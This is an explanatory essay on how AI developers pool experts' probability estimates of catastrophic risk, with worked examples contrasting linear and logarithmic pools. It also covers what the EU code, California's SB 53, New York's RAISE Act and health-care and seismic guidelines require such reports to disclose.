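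Averaging curves can also make a headline date sensitive to small changes in who responds. If half the respondents were sure of a date before 2040 and half were sure of one after 2100, the average curve would stay at about 50% for sixty years. A few extra respondents on either side could then move the headline date by decades.

The same survey asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power within a century. The median answer was 5%, and the mean, which is the linear pool, was 14.4%. A journalist could accurately report either figure, though the mean is almost three times the median. Saeri and colleagues' panel means are also linear pools, so a difference between one of them and another study's median doesn't by itself show that one panel was more worried.

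The Forecasting Research Institute generally reports medians from its forecasting tournaments. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a tournament with 80 subject experts and 89 superforecasters, who have excellent records on shorter-term questions. The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Reporting the two medians separately was a good decision, because a single median would have depended on how many of each group the organisers happened to recruit, as the mean did in the malware workshop.

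### Developers' verbal ratings

AI companies have mostly avoided choosing a pooling method by not giving probabilities. Jackson and colleagues reviewed developers' safety frameworks, which set thresholds for the level of cyber ability that would require stronger protections. They found that the thresholds generally have no explicit probabilities and rely on words such as "meaningful", "material" and "significant". Microsoft's framework refers to "meaningful uplift" for attackers of low to medium skill, and Amazon's to "material uplift" for a moderately skilled one.

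A few AI developers' safety frameworks contain numbers. Magic sets one threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks, and an early version of OpenAI's framework proposed a doubling of attackers' productivity, which the company later removed. xAI defines a catastrophic misuse as one that causes more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. These numbers are thresholds for a model's capability or an event's severity, not estimates of probability, so they can't be pooled as expert risk estimates.

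Scorecards for individual models have a similar gap. OpenAI's 2024 report rated its o1 model as riskier than its predecessor, but Murray and colleagues point out that the tests behind the rating were not translated into any estimate of real harm.

A company that states its risk threshold in words still has to combine its experts' opinions. Suppose the five people from the malware workshop had to decide whether a model that could solve the hardest task gives criminals "meaningful" help. Group A, who expect the chance of success to rise from 25% to about 72%, would surely say yes. Group B, who expect 38%, might say no. If the five voted, group A would win by three to two, and the company would report "meaningful uplift". A majority vote gives the same answer as comparing the panel's median, 70%, with whatever level counts as meaningful. If a cautious manager acted whenever anybody was worried,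 the decision would depend on the highest estimate. None of the thresholds that Jackson and colleagues quote specifies which of these rules a company should use when its evaluators disagree.

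## Which of these choices must an AI risk report disclose?

The EU's code of practice and the state laws in California and New York require AI developers to assess catastrophic risks, but none of them specifically requires a developer to explain how it combined its experts' estimates. Guidelines for health-care and earthquake studies do require this explanation.

### What AI developers have to report now

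The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs the code agrees to estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, such as large cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. The estimates "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative", so a rating of "moderate" is enough. The code lists expert panels as one way to gather information but doesn't specify how to combine the panel's answers.

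A rating in words can hide the choice of pool. Suppose a developer calls yearly probabilities between 0.1% and 1% "low" and those between 1% and 10% "moderate". The earlier panel of four experts gave 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. Their combined estimate would be rated "moderate" with linear pooling (2.8%) but "low" with logarithmic pooling (0.32%).

Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report containing their risk estimates and a justification for them, but the public gets at most a summary. The European Commission asks for much more detail about model tests than about expert judgment. For each relevant test, the developer must supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs so that officials can interpret the results themselves, but the list of requirements includes no equivalent for experts' answers. Officials can ask why the developer chose a particular method, which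 could include the pooling rule.

The code also requires a safety margin that allows for uncertainty in the assessment. If the limit is 1%, an estimate of 0.32% leaves a threefold margin, which is too small to cover the difference between the pools, because the linear pool is more than eight times as high. In practice, the pooled estimate may not affect whether developers accept a risk, because they can judge that from the model's capabilities alone.

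California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers of very large models. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results when they release a new model. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The law doesn't require a probability or a pooling method. It covers only "foreseeable and material" risks, but doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as material.

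The California Legislature also prohibited materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose a developer with a 1% limit calculates both pools and publishes only the logarithmic result, 0.32%. That could mislead readers, but the developer could reply that logarithmic pooling is a recognised method. It's unclear whether the prohibition would apply.

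The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the transparency reports required by New York and California as identical. New York therefore also asks for summaries and results, without specifying numbers or a pooling method. Illinois has its own law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

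*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds that the EU AI Act, SB 53 and the commitments that 16 developers signed at a summit in Seoul leave the details of risk assessment largely undefined. The EU code asks for "state of the art" methods, but there is no consensus on what those are. The workshop paper calls for quantitative risk models with "transparent and tiered disclosure".

### What other fields ask for

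*Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021) proposes default methods for studies that help health services decide which treatments to pay for. Analysts fit a distribution to each expert's answers and combine the distributions by "linear pooling with equal weighting of experts". Anyone who departs from the defaults should justify the change and test how much it affects the results. Analysts should also record the experts' reasons and conflicts of interest, and "all methodological choices for the elicitation must be documented and justified". The defaults include no explicit instruction to publish each expert's distribution, though analysts should explore why the experts differ.

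Bojke and colleagues described equally weighted linear pooling as common and easy to use, and found little evidence for or against most elicitation methods. A default can still be useful because it makes studies easier to compare, and people who depart from it have to explain why.

Their review covered 16 sets of guidelines, including a widely cited one from the European Food Safety Authority. The guidelines agreed on only a few points, including that experts should give reasons for their judgments and that aggregation should come after elicitation.

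Earthquake analysts have more detailed requirements, which grew out of the dispute between the two US hazard studies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) are named after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, the seven specialists who examined that dispute. The guidelines describe four levels of study. At Level 4, each expert on a panel builds a separate model. At the three lower levels, a team reviews the available data and other scientists' models and builds a single model.

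A Level 4 report should include each expert's own report as an appendix and discuss "the methodology used to aggregate the expert assessments and the associated justifications". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission doesn't prescribe a formula for this. Lower-level studies have no individual distributions to publish, but the team should justify the weight it gives each alternative and explain why it left out any it considered too implausible. Site-specific studies should give the mean hazard, five percentiles from the 5th to the 95th, and an analysis of which sources of uncertainty contribute most. A review panel follows the work as it proceeds and writes a closing letter on whether the documentation is complete.

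| Rule or guideline | Numerical estimate | Pooling method | Individual judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Optional | Reasons for methods, if officials ask | Not specified |
| SB 53 | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| RAISE Act | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Health-care defaults | Required | Required, with linear pooling as the default | Reasons recorded, publication not specified |
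| Level 4 earthquake studies | Required | Required, with a justification | Required |

### A test for disclosure

No report can describe every choice its analysts made. A developer should disclose a choice if a defensible alternative could change the decision its report supports. This test is a proposal and doesn't come from any of these laws or guidelines. It resembles Keith's view that combining experts' judgments is difficult only when the conclusion depends on the method.

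An alternative is defensible if someone could give a good reason for it before seeing the experts' answers. The linear and logarithmic pools both meet this test, but halving an expert's weight because that expert's answer would delay a product does not.

The decision will often be whether to release a model, based on comparing the estimate with a limit. Some reports give an estimate without naming a decision. The test doesn't justify omissions in these reports, because readers may compare the estimate with their own limits.

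Several choices can together change a report's conclusion even if none of them would alone. Suppose the limit is 5% and the four-expert panel's linear pool is 2.8%. Leaving out the expert who said 0.01% raises the pool to 3.7%, and adding another expert who says 10% raises it to 4.2%. Doing both raises it to 5.3%, which is above the limit. An analyst should therefore try plausible combinations before concluding that a choice doesn't matter.

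The developer also has an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. It should publish the results of the main alternatives, so that readers don't have to take its word for it.

### Applying the test

The next table applies the test to the four-expert panel with a limit of 1%. Each change in its first seven rows moves the estimate across the limit.

| Choice | A possible alternative | Change in the estimate | Disclosure |
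|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling rule | Logarithmic pool instead of linear | 2.8% to 0.32% | Must |
| What the analyst reports | Median answer instead of linear pool | 2.8% to 0.55% | Must |
| Weights | 5% of the weight for the highest expert, linear pool | 2.8% to 0.85% | Must |
| Excluded experts | Leave out the highest expert, linear pool | 2.8% to 0.37% | Must |
| Panel selection | Two more experts who say 10%, logarithmic pool | 0.32% to 1.05% | Must |
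| Ties to the developer | Leave out the two lowest experts if they are employees, logarithmic pool | 0.32% to 3.2% | Must |
| Overconfidence adjustment | Reduce the log odds by a quarter, logarithmic pool | 0.32% to 1.3% | Must if it could change the decision, otherwise should |
| Level of pooling | Pool each step instead of the whole scenario | None for a single question | Must if the analyst combines several estimates |
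| Zeros | Replace zeros with a different small number | None, since nobody said zero | Must with a logarithmic pool, may with a linear one |
| Division of the harm | Ask about each kind of catastrophe separately | Depends on the experts' answers | Must with a logarithmic pool, may with a linear one |

The choice of pool matters for a wide range of weights. Suppose the highest expert has weight w and the other three share the rest equally. The average of the other three is 0.37%, so the linear pool reaches the limit when

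10% × w + 0.37% × (1 − w) = 1%,

which gives a weight of about 6.5%. The same calculation with log odds shows that the logarithmic pool reaches 1% only when w is about 49%. For any weight between these two, the linear pool is above the limit and the logarithmic pool is below it.

A developer that reports an "average" must also say whether it averaged probabilities, log odds or percentiles. In the pipe-break study, this choice changed one median by a factor of 40.

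When experts give percentiles, the curve the analyst draws through them can matter just as much. For Expert B in the first section, a lognormal curve gave a mean of $50 billion. If the analyst decides that damage above $1 trillion is impossible and cuts the curve off there, the median hardly changes, but the mean falls to about $19 billion. A report that compares expected losses must therefore describe the curve and any cut-off.

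The level of pooling has no effect on a single yes/no question, but it can change the result of a longer calculation. In the ransomware example, pooling each factor gave an expected loss of $516 million, while pooling the totals gave $867 million. If a regulator set a limit of $700 million, the first result would be within it and the second would exceed it.

The small number that replaces an estimate of zero can change the logarithmic pool severalfold, as in the earlier example. It hardly affects the linear pool, so a developer that uses the linear pool can leave the number out of its report.

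The choice of how to divide harm into categories is similar. In the earlier example, asking about biological and cyber catastrophes separately cut the logarithmic pool from 10.1% to 2.2% but left the linear pool unchanged. Different categories could also change the experts' answers, so it's still good practice to publish the questionnaire's wording.

The overconfidence adjustment in the pipe-break study is an example of a choice that a report should disclose but doesn't have to, because the mean for 7-inch breaks remained below the criterion after the adjustment. Readers who use a different criterion may still want to know about it. An adjustment in the other direction needs the same scrutiny, because extremising the four-expert linear pool with an exponent of only 1.3 lowers it from 2.8% to just under 1%.

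The report must disclose who chose the panel, what qualifications they looked for, how many people they approached and how many took part. Adding two worried experts would push the logarithmic pool above 1%, whereas bringing the linear pool below 1% would take eight more experts whose estimate is 0.01%. A developer that uses the logarithmic pool therefore has particular reason to explain why it didn't invite more worried experts.

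The developer must also disclose how many of the experts have financial ties to it, and whether removing them would change the result. This matters most if the developer's employees give lower risk estimates than the outsiders, as in the table, where removing the two employees puts both pools above the limit.

Regulators must also have each expert's answers, because they can't check the developer's calculations without them. The public should have them too, unless publication would identify someone who was promised confidentiality.

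### A sample disclosure

A developer could describe the four-expert panel as follows. The dates and the details about recruitment are invented.

> We estimate a 2.8% chance that this model, if released with its current safeguards, will contribute to a catastrophe within a year. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Our limit is 1%, so we have postponed the release. The estimate is the equally weighted average of four experts' probabilities. Expert 1 said 10%, Expert 2 said 1%, Expert 3 said 0.1% and Expert 4 said 0.01%. Expert 1 accounts for 90% of the total, and the average of the other three is 0.37%. A logarithmic pool of all four is 0.32%, which is below our limit. We use the average because the experts disagree about whether criminals could get around our safeguards, and we don't know who is right. Expert 1 thinks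 they could do so within weeks. We chose the pooling rule, the weights and the limit on March 2, and the experts answered on April 20. We asked one question about all kinds of catastrophe together. We didn't exclude anyone or adjust any answers. Our safety team invited 15 people with at least five years' experience in biosecurity or cybersecurity, and these four accepted. One has done paid work for us, but leaving that person out would not bring the average below our limit. The regulator has the experts' full reasons, including some details that we consider unsafe to publish.

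Readers can tell from the sentence about paid work that the conflict of interest doesn't affect the decision. They can also infer that the expert with the conflict isn't Expert 1, because the average would fall below 1% without Expert 1, but they can't tell which of the other three it is.

A developer that preferred the logarithmic pool could publish the same numbers with 0.32% as the headline. To justify that choice, it would need a reason to believe that the experts' errors cancel out on a log scale or that each expert knows something the others don't, because reducing the influence of outliers isn't a sufficient justification.

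### Choosing the rule in advance

A developer that chooses how to combine the experts' answers after seeing them can pick from twelve estimates, even with only two pooling rules, three sets of weights, and a decision about whether to exclude one expert.

The remedy, again, is to settle the method before calculating the result. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggests that earthquake teams "lock down" their model by handing it to the analyst who will do the final calculations, so that nobody changes it while writing the report. An AI developer could similarly file its plan with a regulator before the experts answer. The plan should specify the question, the pooling rule, the weights and the grounds for excluding an expert.

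When the analysts have a good reason to depart from the plan, for example because an expert misread the question, they should publish the result of the original plan beside the new one.

Choosing the pooling rule in advance only partly solves the problem. If every expert is likely to give a probability below 50%, the developer can predict that the logarithmic pool will be lower than the linear pool and choose the more convenient rule before seeing any answers. The report should therefore give both results when they lead to different decisions. A regulator could also set the default rule, as Bojke and colleagues do for health care, and require anyone who uses another rule to compare its result with the default.

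### Too many numbers, or too much detail

Readers may find several estimates confusing, and a journalist may quote only the most dramatic one. The test keeps the list short by requiring an alternative estimate only when it could change the decision. If the pools are 1.5% and 1.4% and the limit is 5%, the developer can report one and add that the other was almost the same. If the pools are 2.8% and 0.32% and the limit is 1%, publishing only one would make the evidence look more decisive than it is.

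Anonymity is harder to protect on a small panel, because even unnamed answers can identify people. Withholding some of the numbers may not help. Suppose a developer publishes both pools for the panel of four, along with the highest and lowest answers, but keeps the middle two secret. Readers can work out the sum of the missing probabilities from the linear pool and the product of their odds from the logarithmic pool. Those two figures are enough to calculate both answers, unless the developer has rounded the pools heavily. If the experts need their answers kept private, the developer should publish the pools and give the individual answers only to the regulator.

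The experts' reasons may also contain dangerous information. An expert might explain which step in making a biological weapon is hardest and how a model could help with it. Probabilities for each step can also reveal which is hardest. A 90% chance of obtaining a pathogen and a 5% chance of growing enough of it would show an attacker where to look for help. The developer can publish each expert's probability for the whole scenario and leave the steps out of the public version.

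Regulators need the fuller version to check the work. Signatories of the EU code must already give the AI Office an unredacted report, except where national security law prevents it. A California law allows developers to redact details to protect public safety, trade secrets or security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted information for five years. But the law's section on transparency reports doesn't require them to give the state an unredacted copy, so state officials may see no more of a release assessment than the public does.

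Safety is a poor reason to keep the pooling rule itself secret, because knowing that a developer used an equally weighted linear pool doesn't help anyone build a weapon.

Strict requirements for numerical estimates could also encourage developers to use words instead. A regulator can avoid this by applying the same test to verbal ratings. If four experts rate a risk "high", "moderate", "low" and "low", the most common rating is "low" and the most cautious is "high". A developer that reports "low" should say how the experts voted and why it used the most common rating.
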